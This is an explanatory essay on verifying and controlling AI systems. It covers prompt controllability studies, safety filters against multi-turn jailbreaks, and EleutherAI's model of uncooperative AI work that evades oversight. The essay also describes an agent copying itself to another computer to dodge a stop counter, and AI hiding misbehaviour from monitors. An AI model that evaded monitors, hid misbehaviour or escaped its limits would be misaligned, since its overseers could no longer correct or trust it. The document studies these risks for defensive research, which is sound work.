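Undecidability rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about individual programs. Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing machines with five working states, started on a blank tape, to illustrate how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. The longest-running machine known to stop took 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had been able to show whether about 40 others ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof, confirming that no five-state machine that stops runs for longer. This success may not extend much further, since one six-state machine runs for more than 10^36,534 steps before stopping.

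Some safe systems cannot be proved safe. If every safe system had a proof, a computer could search through all possible proofs while simulating the system, and it would eventually find either a proof of safety or an instance of harm. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Developers can respond by deploying only systems they have proved safe, but they will then have to give up some that would never have caused harm.

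A fixed time limit also removes the undecidability. To find out whether a program does harm in its first million steps, one can run a copy in isolation for a million steps. The same holds for Ellen's practical horizon of hundreds of years, which is also finite. But the copy needs the same inputs as the original, and those may depend on people, markets and the weather. Checking every possible input is rarely feasible, because a message of only 100 bits can take about 10^30 forms.

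### AI that always stops

Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and propose building AI from parts that always finish running. A feedforward neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, so it always produces an output. A second program, the judge, checks that output and replaces it with a harmless default if it breaks the rules. Whatever the network has learned, the system releases only outputs that have passed this check or the default.

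This guarantee can fail when an agent calls the network repeatedly, because the loop may never end and the judge has approved only single outputs. Melo and colleagues therefore propose adding a counter that forces the agent into one of a few final states after a limited number of steps. They suggest about 32 final states, so that specialists could examine each one, and a limit of around 2^80 steps. Running that many steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps per second, so a useful limit would have to be far lower.

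They also describe a reward of the form R(s) − C(t), where R(s) is the value of reaching state s and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time until it exceeds any possible R(s). This gives an AI a reason to stop only if the AI pursues the reward, whereas a counter that operators enforce from outside doesn't depend on what the AI is trying to do.

Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal makes safety easier to check but doesn't make the AI safe. Writing the judge remains the main difficulty. The judge would also have to account for effects that continue after the program ends. For example, an agent could start a copy of itself on another computer and then stop on schedule. If operators restart an agent every morning, its interaction with the world also has no end. The proposal would help with the self-sustaining AI that concerns Ellen only if people could enforce the counter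 on every copy.

### The cost of checking every state

A procedure that is certain to finish may still take too long. Engineers use grids to compute viability kernels, and each extra variable multiplies the number of cells. The table assumes 100 points per variable and a computer that checks a million cells per second.

| Variables | Cells | Time for one round of deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 0.01 seconds |
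| 4 | 10⁸ | Under 2 minutes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 8 | 10¹⁶ | About 300 years |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | About 3 million years |

A drone's position and velocity already account for six variables. A computer 10,000 times faster could handle only two more variables in the same time.

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids the grid when a neural network chooses the inputs. The method starts with a set of possible states, calculates a simple shape that is certain to contain every possible next state, and then repeats the calculation from that shape. To keep each step fast, it encloses the network's curved response between straight lines.

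The shapes are larger than the true sets, and the excess can build up. Suppose that in the small example x starts between 0 and 4 and a network has learned the rule u = −0.25·x, with inputs still limited to between −1 and 1. The next state is 0.95·x, so x moves closer to 0 at every step. But if we use only the range of u, from −1 to 0, and ignore how u depends on x, the next state could be anywhere from −1 to 4.8. Repeating this calculation gives upper bounds of 6.0, 7.8 and 10.2, so after four steps we could no longer rule out harm, even though the system is safe.

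Everett and colleagues track how the input depends on the state. They report bounds five times tighter than the leading earlier method's, in 150 times less computing time, and they apply their method to a system with 270 variables, for which a grid would need 10^540 cells. In exchange, the method is approximate. If the calculated shapes never touch the unsafe set, the system is safe for the number of steps covered. If they do, the system may be unsafe or the shapes may be too large. The method also requires known equations and limits on the noise, and it tests one particular network, not every possible controller.

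Working backwards can avoid some false alarms. Suppose a robot will pass an obstacle on the left or the right, depending on where it starts. A single shape without dents or holes that contains both routes also contains the obstacle, so the forward calculation can't exclude a collision. Rober and colleagues instead enclose the states from which the network would steer the robot into the obstacle, and check that the robot doesn't start in any of them. Running a network backwards is difficult because many inputs can give the same output, so the set they compute is also larger than the true one. They used this approach to certify a system with six variables.

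Engineers can also train a neural network to estimate the best margin of safety that a controller can guarantee from each state. Training adjusts the network until its estimates nearly satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at a large sample of states. This method needs no grid, but a good fit at the sampled states doesn't guarantee correct estimates elsewhere. If the network put the boundary in the small example at 5.2 instead of 5, a start at 5.1 would count as safe even though it lies outside the kernel.

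Testing can reduce this risk. If a system stays safe from 1,000 randomly chosen starting states, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such states lead to failure. That may be enough when the starting state is random, but an opponent would look for the states that lead to failure. Researchers also test language models on samples of prompts, because nobody has equations that describe how users behave.

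## Measuring and enforcing control in dialogues with language models

Researchers can treat a prompt to a language model as a control input and ask which outputs the prompt can make the model produce. They first tried this in 2023. Early that year, users led a popular chatbot into statements that many readers found spooky or outrageous, and its operator restricted access. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) asked in *Taming AI Bots* whether a user could steer a chatbot into any state by choosing the right prompts.

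Soatto and colleagues define the state as the most recent stretch of text, to which the user and the chatbot add in turn. Almost all possible strings of words are gibberish, so they consider only "meaningful" sentences, which people could assemble from pieces of text on the internet. These include lies and abuse. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it could in principle produce almost any sentence eventually. They therefore call a model controllable only if, for each meaningful sentence, some input will almost certainly lead to it within a limited number of steps.

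They prove that a user can control the last few words of a conversation under a strong condition. Whatever the rest of the text is, each possible next word must result from a different choice of word at one particular position. They argue that well-trained models come close to this for the meanings of sentences rather than single words, but they state it as a postulate. Their experiments test a different assumption, that one internal representation can both predict words and distinguish meanings. The conclusion that chatbots are controllable therefore rests on an idealised model rather than on measurements of how far prompts can steer a real one.

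If the conclusion is right, an adversary could steer a chatbot anywhere. Soatto and colleagues add that designers could also steer it away from toxic sentences, much as a robot plans a path around obstacles. But controllability alone doesn't guarantee that designers can do this, because the user also acts on the conversation. Suppose x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + v(t), where the designer chooses u between −1 and 1 and the user chooses v between −1.5 and 1.5. Either could bring x to any value if the other did nothing. When both act, the user can raise x by at least 0.5 per step whatever the designer does.

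Designers have inputs that users lack. In *When control meets large language models*, Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026) survey methods that edit a model's parameters or intervene in its internal activity, as well as methods that optimise prompts. They write that control theory and language models have converged rapidly since 2023.

### Which words a prompt can produce

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) measured a narrower kind of control in three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. They took short passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and chose a target token for each. They then searched automatically for a prompt of a few tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the model's most likely next token. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passage-target pairs if some prompt of at most k tokens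 achieves this for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the pairs.

| Target token | Share reached with at most 10 prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| The token that really came next in the passage | Over 97% in all three models |
| One of the 75 tokens the model already ranked highest | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn at random from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

With k = 10, ε is therefore at most 0.03 for the first kind of target and at most 0.54 for the last. The true values may be lower, because the search can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

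Among the random targets that the search reached, the prompts needed for unlikely tokens were about as short as those needed for likely ones. In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the model's least likely continuations its most likely one. So even if safety testing finds that a harmful continuation has a tiny probability under ordinary prompts, a user may still be able to find a prompt that produces it.

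Bhargava and colleagues also prove a limit on what a prompt can achieve in self-attention, the part of a language model in which tokens exchange information. The fixed passage contributes to the layer's output, and part of that contribution may be at right angles to the output the user wants. The prompt has to cancel this unwanted part. Each prompt token can cancel at most an amount γ, which depends on the passage, the layer's weights and the size of the numbers that represent the tokens. If the unwanted part is larger than k·γ, no prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output. For example, if the unwanted part has size 3 and γ = 0.5, five tokens are too few, and six may or may not be enough.

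The theorem covers a single layer and the experiments cover whole models, so together they don't fully describe what a prompt can do. The experiments also test only the next token, which is always the one with the highest probability under the model. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs, chatbots and tool-using agents for later work.

### Measuring control over a conversation

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that Apple released in January 2026, extends the question to conversations of several turns. The state x(t) is the opening text at turn 0 and the model's latest reply after that, whereas under the definition used so far it would be the whole conversation. The control input u(t) is the user's message. A readout map h turns each reply into a measurement, y(t) = h(x(t)), such as its length or formality.

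The reachable set from one opening contains every measurement that some series of messages can produce by a given turn. A system is controllable on a set of measurements if users can reach all of them from every opening. Cheng and colleagues estimate both reachability and controllability by experiment, so they need only the model's inputs and outputs.

They divide the possible measurements into N bins and draw messages at random from a distribution that the tester chooses. The estimate ignores any bin that these random conversations hit with a probability below p. The number of conversations needed follows in three steps:

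1. A bin with a probability of at least p escapes all m conversations with a probability of at most (1 − p)^m.
2. There are at most N such bins, so the chance of missing at least one is no more than N·(1 − p)^m.
3. To keep this below δ, the tester needs m ≥ log(δ/N)/log(1 − p).

There must also be at least one conversation for each bin, which gives the full bound:

m ≥ max(N, log(δ/N)/log(1 − p)).

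For ten bins and δ = p = 0.05, the formula requires 104 conversations. Cheng and colleagues checked this on the model Gemma3-4B, using 10,000 replies as a stand-in for the true distribution. About 40 samples would have been enough, so the bound was roughly 2.5 times higher than necessary. The required number rises quickly as p falls. With eight bins and p = 0.001, it is 5,073 conversations (a worked example in the paper gives 2,204, which is too few).

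To estimate controllability, the tester repeats the procedure from k random openings and keeps only the bins reached from all of them. The aim is to find the bins that users can reach from at least a share 1 − α of openings, which requires

k ≥ log(ε·δ_C)/log(1 − α).

The parameter ε limits the weight of bins that the estimate wrongly keeps, and δ_C is the chance of exceeding that limit because the sample has too few openings. Each opening also adds a chance that its reachable set is incomplete, so using more openings requires more conversations from each. With α = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and 95% overall confidence, one valid plan is to run 198 conversations from each of 64 openings, or about 12,700 in total.

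The estimate can include bins that don't belong in it and, contrary to what Cheng and colleagues write, can also omit bins that do. For example, a bin that users can reach from 95% of openings meets the 90% requirement, but it would remain in the estimate after a comparison of 64 openings only about 4% of the time. A finding of full controllability is therefore better supported than a finding that a model falls short of it.

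### Asking for a formal story

In the main experiment, a simulated user asked three small models for a story with a given degree of formality between 0 and 1, as rated by another neural network. After a wrong answer, the user repeated the request and told the model the story's score. Each conversation had an unrelated opening and up to five turns. None of the models became fully controllable without examples in the request. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were fully controllable by turn five, but SmolLM3-3B was not.

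Full controllability here means that users can get within 0.1 of every degree of formality from about nine openings in ten. It does not mean that the model delivers what the user asks for. Qwen3-4B came closest, with a typical error of 0.09. Three of its conversations, which Cheng and colleagues picked at random, show the feedback at work:

| Requested formality | First answer | Later answers |
|---|---|---|
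| 25.65% | 12.27% | 25.24% |
| 76.19% | 64.04% | 76.31% |
| 96.31% | 99.72% | 99.64%, 99.62%, 99.64%, then the second answer again, word for word |

In the first two conversations, the correction removes nearly all of the error. In the third, the model received feedback four times that its answer was too formal, but hardly changed it. The result still counts as a success because it is within the tolerance of 0.1. More generally, Cheng and colleagues found that answers often overshot the target, even though the feedback included both the requested and the measured value.

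Control of one property said little about control of another:

| Task, with five examples | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of formality | Partly controllable | Fully controllable | Fully controllable |
| Even or odd number | Not fully controllable | Fully controllable | Not fully controllable |
| Average word length from 2 to 10 letters | 18% of the range | 7% of the range | 61% of the range |

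SmolLM3-3B usually gave an even or odd number as requested, but it failed the controllability test, which requires success from nearly all openings, not just a good average.

Image generators were the clearest case of reachability without useful control. Two of them could produce every level of colour saturation, but the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested, so a user would not have known which prompt would produce the level they wanted.

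Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the formality task without examples. The controllable range grew with model size, but accuracy improved less. Even the 14-billion-parameter model missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random answers. Current flagship models may well follow such requests more closely, but the study didn't test any.

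### What random prompts miss

Controllability is useful when a user wants a formal letter, but it is a weakness when the property being controlled is whether a reply helps someone do harm. A developer wants safe replies to be reachable from every opening and harmful replies to be unreachable for every user. GenCtrl gives much better evidence that safe replies are reachable than that harmful ones are unreachable.

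Suppose one random prompt in a million leads to a harmful reply. A test of 104 conversations would have a 99.99% chance of missing every such prompt. With only two bins, safe and unsafe, the bound would require about 3.7 million conversations to find a harmful bin this rare with 95% confidence. A service that received 100 million similar prompts a day would produce about 100 harmful replies in that time.

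Even a very large sample covers only prompts from the tester's distribution. Cheng and colleagues state that the guarantees don't carry over to a new distribution of prompts, set of openings or way of scoring replies. Attackers can also search for prompts, as Bhargava and colleagues did, and quickly find one that random sampling would almost never produce. The openings in the formality test were also harmless small talk, and Cheng and colleagues cite Wolf and colleagues (2024) for the finding that models take longer to steer when the earlier text conflicts with the task.

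Random testing is still useful for checking whether a safeguard responds to ordinary users, but bounding what hostile users can do requires considering the worst input.

### A game between an AI and its user

Bajcsy and Fisac treat the AI as the controller and the user's behaviour as the disturbance. They define safety as meeting a person's critical needs at all times. These needs, such as not being electrocuted, set fixed limits on what the AI may do, while preferences, such as a friendly tone, can give way to other goals.

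The joint state consists of the condition of the world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal record of the interaction. All three change with what the AI and the person do. Nobody has access to all three, and the AI can work only with its own record. We therefore need to distinguish the true failure set, the states of the world and the person in which a critical need goes unmet, from the inferred failure set, the internal states in which the AI judges that this may have happened. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that the inferred set could be specified through general rules written by designers or a model's common sense. It could also come from users, who might mention an allergy or react in a way that shows the AI a topic distresses them.

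A margin ℓ measures how far the AI's internal state z is from the inferred failure set, and is negative inside it. The value of a state is the smallest margin that the AI can guarantee over all future time:

V(z) = max over AI policies, min over human behaviour, of the lowest ℓ(z(t)) for t ≥ 0.

States where V is zero or more are safe, and together they form the viability kernel of this game.

The minimum covers only behaviour that the designers allow for, and their example of a child in a kitchen shows how much depends on this. The child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot is about to reply "take a bowl". Nothing harmful has happened yet, but the child might choose a metal bowl and put it in the microwave, which can start a fire. Whether the reply is safe depends on what the child might do next:

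| Behaviour the designers allow for | "Take a bowl" | "Take a microwave-safe bowl" |
|---|---|---|
| The child waits for each instruction and answers questions truthfully | Safe, because the chatbot can still ask what the bowl is made of | Safe |
| The child may start the microwave without waiting, but follows instructions correctly | Unsafe | Safe |
| The child may do anything at all | Unsafe | Unsafe |

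In the last row, no reply is safe, because the child could microwave a metal bowl whatever the chatbot wrote. So no guarantee can cover every possible human action in a kitchen with a microwave and a metal bowl. Bajcsy and Fisac let designers exclude some behaviour from the guarantee, such as a person knowingly doing something harmful. The AI can hardly ever act if designers exclude too little, but the guarantee no longer covers what real children do if they exclude too much.

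### The filter and what its guarantee assumes

An AI that always played this game to win would be safe but of little help. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose a safety filter that leaves the AI's normal behaviour alone until the last safe moment. The filter includes a fallback policy designed only to prevent failure, and a monitor that checks whether this policy would still succeed after the AI's proposed action. If it would, an intervention rule allows the action. Otherwise, the rule substitutes an action that passes the check. In the middle row of the table, the monitor would reject "take a bowl" and the rule would substitute the more specific instruction.

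Their theorem states that the filtered AI never enters its inferred failure set, however badly its normal policy behaves. The guarantee depends on these conditions:

1. The monitor judges the starting state to be safe under the fallback policy.
2. The monitor predicts correctly whether the fallback will succeed.
3. The person's behaviour stays within the range that the designers allowed for.
4. The AI's model correctly describes how its internal state will change.

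The theorem holds even with a weak fallback, but the filter then intervenes more often and confines the conversation to a smaller set of states.

The guarantee protects a real person only if the AI's inferred failure set also covers the real failures. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a chatbot that makes a racist remark and doesn't detect its effect on the user. Under the theorem, this conversation would count as safe because the AI's internal state never entered the inferred failure set. They also note that a filter protects people only if unauthorised parties can't remove or alter it.

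Another weakness of the proposed equation for V is that it takes the worst case over human actions but an average over what the AI observes next. Suppose an action leads to a margin of 1 with 90% probability and −1 with 10% probability, depending on the next observation. The average is 0.8, so the action looks safe, although it ends in failure 10% of the time. A filter that has to prevent every failure would need to take the worst case over observations too.

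Bajcsy and Fisac proposed this as a research programme and did not test a working filter. They gave anecdotal evidence that GPT-4 could recognise a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard, and could point out that instructions for making popcorn hadn't mentioned what the bowl was made of. They expect that filters built from learned parts will provide only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. If 100 million people each had one conversation a week with a chatbot, a filter that worked in 99.99% of conversations would still fail in about 10,000 of them every week.

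### Filters for agents and long conversations

Pandya and colleagues (2025), including Bajcsy and Fisac, built such a filter in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Most guardrails for language models block outputs they classify as harmful. They argue that refusing to act isn't always safe, for example when an agent is driving a car. Their guardrail monitors the agent's proposed actions and replaces risky ones with safer ones. They train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, and it can work with different underlying models. In simulated driving and online shopping, it kept agents away from collisions and bankruptcy while largely preserving task performance.

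*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) presents a filter against attacks in which a user leads a model towards harmful replies gradually, over several messages that may each look harmless. The filter uses a neural network, trained to act as a barrier function, to score the conversation. If the user's next message would take the score across a safety threshold, the filter blocks the message before the model answers it. In the paper's comparisons with safety training, protective prompts and small guardrail models, the filter defended better against these attacks and struck a better balance between safety, helpfulness and avoiding needless refusals.

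Both filters assess the safety of the whole interaction, which improves on checking each reply separately. But both learn the boundary of the safe region from data, so they can err in the same way as the learned safety margins in the previous section, and attackers will look for such errors. Good results against known attacks are therefore weaker evidence of safety against new attacks than a low failure rate among ordinary users would be of safety in ordinary use.

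### From replies to outcomes

Most of these studies measure text, and text is only one of the things that determine what happens to a user. The small example from earlier sections shows how large the gap can be. Let x be how far a user's debts have moved from a manageable level, and suppose that they grow by 20% per period. A chatbot can set the tone of its advice y to any value between −1 and 1, but each piece of advice changes the debt by only a tenth of that:

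x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + 0.1·y(t).

The chatbot's text is perfectly controllable, but once x passes 0.5, even the strongest advice removes less debt in each period than accrues, so no reply can stop the debt from growing. A bank that could freeze the interest might solve the problem without controlling the chatbot.

A filter can also approve every reply in a conversation that ends badly. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that reported only true evidence could still make a user certain of something false by choosing which truths to report. A filter that checked each reply for accuracy would have found nothing to block. To prevent that false certainty, the filter would have to track the user's beliefs, which it can only infer from their messages. Someone becoming convinced of a delusion and someone writing a novel about it may send very similar messages.

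The driving and shopping tests come closer to measuring what matters because they track outcomes, such as collisions and bankruptcies, rather than types of text. However, a simulator determines the effects of each action, and real drivers and shoppers may react differently. For chatbots, researchers could randomly assign users to a version with or without a filter, then compare their financial losses, injuries or lasting false beliefs over the following months. They would have to measure these outcomes directly because a filter can reduce the number of harmful replies without reducing any of them.

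## Models of control lost across a society

People could lose control gradually across a society as companies, governments and laboratories hand more of their work to AI. The state equation still applies, but the state must also include how much work AI does, how well people can oversee it and how much influence they keep over the results. Researchers can't measure most of these quantities directly. Some researchers write equations and estimate the missing values, while others describe the feedback loops in words or map who can give commands to whom.

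### A race between oversight and evasion

In 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published a model of AI systems that help build later AI systems. In the model, uncooperative work makes later systems harder to oversee and passes on the tendency to be uncooperative, while cooperative work makes them easier to oversee and correct. The model measures cooperation by task, so an AI that works against its overseers on one task in twenty does 5% uncooperative work.

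| Variable | Meaning | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| q | Uncooperative share of AI work | 0.05 |
| h | Human work divided by AI work | 5 |
| b | Known misbehaviour that developers have not yet fixed | 0.44 |
| s | Known misbehaviour that they have fixed | 0.56 |
| e | Obstacles to noticing misbehaviour | 1 |

The last three are relative amounts, so only their proportions matter. Fixes stop a share z = s/(b + s + e) of uncooperative work, and z starts at 28%. One unit of time in the model passes whenever AI work grows by a factor of about 2.72. EleutherAI's central estimate is that AI work doubles every five months, so a unit lasts about seven months.

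With EleutherAI's central values, and two rates close to 1 rounded to 1, the equations are

G = 0.062·(1 − q + h) + k·q
F = 1 − q + h + k·q − 0.7·z·G
q′ = 1.75·[(1 − z)·G/F − q]
h′ = −h
b′ = (1 − q + h)/F − 1.27·b − b
s′ = 1.27·b − s
e′ = 1 + 2q/F − e,

where a prime means the rate of change per unit of time. G is the uncooperative work that would appear if nobody stopped any of it. Part of it is leakage, the 6.2% of cooperative and human work that accidentally produces uncooperative AI. The rest comes from uncooperative work reproducing itself at a rate k, which is 1 if it does so as well as cooperative work does. F is the total amount of new work. It is slightly reduced because 70% of the work that fixes stop is lost, while the other 30% becomes cooperative.

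Two feedback loops oppose each other. In the first, cooperative work uncovers misbehaviour and developers fix it at a rate of 1.27, so less uncooperative work gets through. In the second, uncooperative work creates new ways to escape notice (the term 2q/F), so fixes stop less of it. The 1 in the equation for e represents obstacles that arise without any intent to evade, because larger and more automated systems are harder to monitor.

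In EleutherAI's central run, AI work catches up with human work after about a year. The uncooperative share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when AI does ten times as much work as people. It then rises very slowly and settles near 25%.

The rise occurs because self-reproduction becomes more important as people do less of the work. Suppose that human work has become negligible and that 5 of every 100 units of AI work are uncooperative. The other 95 units leak 5.9, and the 5 reproduce themselves, which makes 10.9. Fixes stop about a quarter of this, so 8.1 units get through. Since 2 units are lost altogether, the uncooperative share of new work is 8.1 out of 98, or 8.2%, and the overall share rises. The same calculation for other shares gives:

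| Uncooperative share now | Share of uncooperative work that fixes stop | Uncooperative share of new work |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 8.2% |
| 10% | 24% | 12.1% |
| 25% | 19% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 11% | 49.2% |
| 95% | 0.9% | 95.01% |

The share rises towards 25% from below and falls towards it from 50%, so 25% is an attractor. At 95% the share rises again, because hardly any cooperative work is left to find problems. This makes 100% a second attractor, and the boundary between the two basins is at about 93%.

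The equations also show when falling this far behind in oversight becomes permanent. When almost all AI work is uncooperative, each unit of cooperative work produces 0.938 new units after leakage. The monitoring it supports turns a little more uncooperative work into cooperative work. Uncooperative dominance is stable if uncooperative work reproduces faster than these two effects combined:

k > 0.938 + 0.168/(1 + 2/k).

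This holds for any k above about 0.994, so the central value of 1 only just meets the condition. At k = 0.95, cooperative work would eventually recover even from a tiny share.

### Which numbers decide the outcome

A small change in k can remove the first attractor, so a society at 25% could still move to the second, even though it would be far from the boundary at 93%. In the table below, the results for k = 1.04 and for the halved fixing rate come from solving the equations above, and EleutherAI reports the others.

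| Change, with everything else at its central value | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| A different starting share | About 25% |
| Half as much leakage from AI work | Just under 10% |
| k below 0.7 | Under 10% |
| k = 1.04 | 100% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Under 10% |
| Six times as fast at fixing known problems | Under 10% |
| Extremely fast fixing | About 8% |
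| Half as fast at fixing known problems | 100% |

Faster fixing has a limited effect because developers can fix only what they have noticed.

The model shows that these mechanisms, with these numbers, produce two attractors, and it helps identify the numbers most worth measuring, but it can't show where the real world is heading. EleutherAI treats any uncooperative share above 10% as high risk and considers the model unreliable there, because it leaves out what a large share might lead to. For example, uncooperative systems could attack oversight directly, or developers could respond to visible trouble by moving resources into safety. The model also doesn't cover whether people would survive, so even its worst outcome is not the one in Ellen's claim.

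The measurements behind EleutherAI's model are weak. EleutherAI took an observed misbehaviour rate of 2.5% from developers' own tests and monitoring and assumed that developers notice half of all misbehaviour, which gave a starting share of 5%. It also counted all misbehaviour as self-reproducing, although hardly any is today. If only a tenth of it were, the uncooperative share would end at about 1.5%. No one has measured k directly, and *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's plain-language guide to the model, calls the point at which misbehaviour no longer needs human help the most important thing to understand.

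When EleutherAI drew the uncertain numbers at random from ranges it considered plausible, 35% of the runs stayed below 10% in the long run. That share depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not a 35% chance of safety. Letting leakage and self-reproduction fluctuate over time lowered the share to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the fluctuations.

### Early warning

David Johnston, the model's main author, wants to develop it into an early warning system. The idea is to keep AI development in a safe zone surrounded by a buffer, and respond as soon as measurements show that it has entered the buffer. In viability theory's terms, the warning has to come while the state is still inside the kernel, and early enough to allow for the delay before a response takes effect. Johnston puts little weight on the model's present predictions because leakage and self-reproduction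 are poorly measured.

Developers see only the misbehaviour that their monitoring catches, so a low count can mean that systems behave well or that they hide misbehaviour well. In EleutherAI's simulations the count still carried some information:

| When AI does | Good outcomes if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Good outcomes if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| As much work as people | 60% | 29% |
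| Five times as much | 79% | 22% |

However, every good run had a bad counterpart whose observed rate of misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely. Observers therefore can't establish safety from a good record, though they can be justified in raising an alarm over a bad one.

EleutherAI proposes to estimate how much misbehaviour audits miss by testing old models again with new methods. For example, an audit might catch misbehaviour in 2% of an old model's tasks. If later audits of the same model on the same kinds of task catch 3% and then 3.9%, and further improvements never raise the figure above 4%, the true rate was probably about 4% and the first audit caught about half of it. This method requires developers to keep old models, tests and records of the models' work. The estimate also arrives late, so EleutherAI suggests that developers could build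 new AI with older, better-understood systems instead of the newest ones.

### Influence lost without a hostile AI

In EleutherAI's model, the danger comes from AI that works against its overseers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if no AI had hostile aims. As *Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarises the argument, AI would gradually outcompete people in the economy and culture, and people would become less able to keep either in line with human values as their role in it shrank.

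A company might replace its accountants with AI because its competitors have. Even if the AI follows every instruction and customers get a cheaper service, the accountants can no longer refuse to falsify the books or threaten to strike, and they pay less income tax. If most companies do the same, workers as a group lose a way to influence both employers and the state, although nobody intended this.

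The government may then have less reason to listen to them. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this with states that rely on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' work. If a government earned most of its income from taxes on AI, it could neglect people's needs without losing revenue. The comparison is better evidence that people would lose influence than that their living standards would fall, since some oil states give their citizens generous services but little say in how the country is run.

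*Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a cycle in which a distorted culture distorts politics, which leads to economic rules that speed up the adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. It claims that the first step is already proven, because recommendation algorithms on social media have radicalised politics and changed election results. The studies of real users discussed earlier were much less conclusive.

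People may start to lose influence before AI can replace them. *Who's in Charge?* predicts that teams of people and AI assistants will compete with people working alone. If such a team works faster, competition will favour it even when its results reflect its members' values less well. A human name on the work will not reveal that those values had less influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. One model it discusses, by Ishizaki and Sugiyama, explicitly excludes outside disruptions other than limited resources. A financial crash, a war or a new law could break the loop, and people who noticed their influence shrinking might vote for such a law. The objection weakens forecasts that disempowerment will happen, but the mechanism could still operate if progress continued.

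A society can also depend on something without losing power over it. Cities depend completely on their water companies and still regulate them. Political influence doesn't always come from work, either. Pensioners do little paid work, but they vote in large numbers and governments try hard to please them. A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners benefit from institutions that still need workers, and that nobody knows how those institutions would behave if they needed hardly anyone. The verbal account identifies links that could matter, but the outcome depends on how strong they are, which a verbal account can't establish.

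### How strong a loop must be

Economists have tried to measure one such loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. They multiply the elasticities of all the links to get the loop's strength.

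Suppose the loop's strength is 0.6. A 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI more capable, which makes research more productive and eventually improves the algorithms by another 0.6%. The next rounds add 0.36%, 0.22% and so on, for a total of 2.5%. The loop amplifies the original improvement, but growth fades unless people keep adding researchers, computers or other inputs. If the strength is 1.2, the rounds add 1.2%, 1.44%, 1.73% and so on, and progress accelerates even without added inputs.

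Automating all research would not guarantee this. If each discovery made the next much harder to find, a laboratory without human researchers could still slow down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that AI's growing part in research does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength from three factors:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1% increase in effort eventually gives about 1% more efficiency.
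2. When algorithms become 1% more efficient, AI gains about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of performance on many tests.
3. Each extra point on the index raises research productivity by some percentage, which is the hardest factor to measure.

The loop sustains itself if the third factor is at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI helps them to estimate that this factor has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents. This gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, below the 1 it needs to sustain itself, although they see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising.

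The conclusion depends on the other factors. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7%, so 9% would exceed it. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. They report OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

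Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be short. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, but AI could not reduce the rest. Acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI getting much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work.

In EleutherAI's model, the speed of AI progress doesn't affect where society ends up, because monitoring and fixing speed up along with everything else. That assumption may be too optimistic. The fixing rate of 1.27 reflects the roughly four months developers now take to halve a known kind of misbehaviour. If AI work doubled every two and a half months instead of every five, and halving a misbehaviour still took four months, the fixing rate per doubling would halve. According to the table of changes above, the uncooperative share would then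 go to 100%. A stronger research loop could therefore make the problem unmanageable even if no AI became less cooperative.

The same test could apply to gradual disempowerment. If a 10% loss of economic influence led to a 5% loss of political influence, which led to a further 2.5% loss of economic influence, the loop's strength would be 0.25 and the economic loss would level off at about 13%. An argument that the losses would continue until people had no influence left would need evidence that the loop's strength is at least 1 or that something outside the loop keeps reducing their influence.

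### Mapping controllers and commands

Safety engineers often analyse a system without estimating how fast anything grows. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt a method from safety-critical industries to systems that contain AI. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
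2. Draw the control structure, showing who commands what and what feedback they receive.
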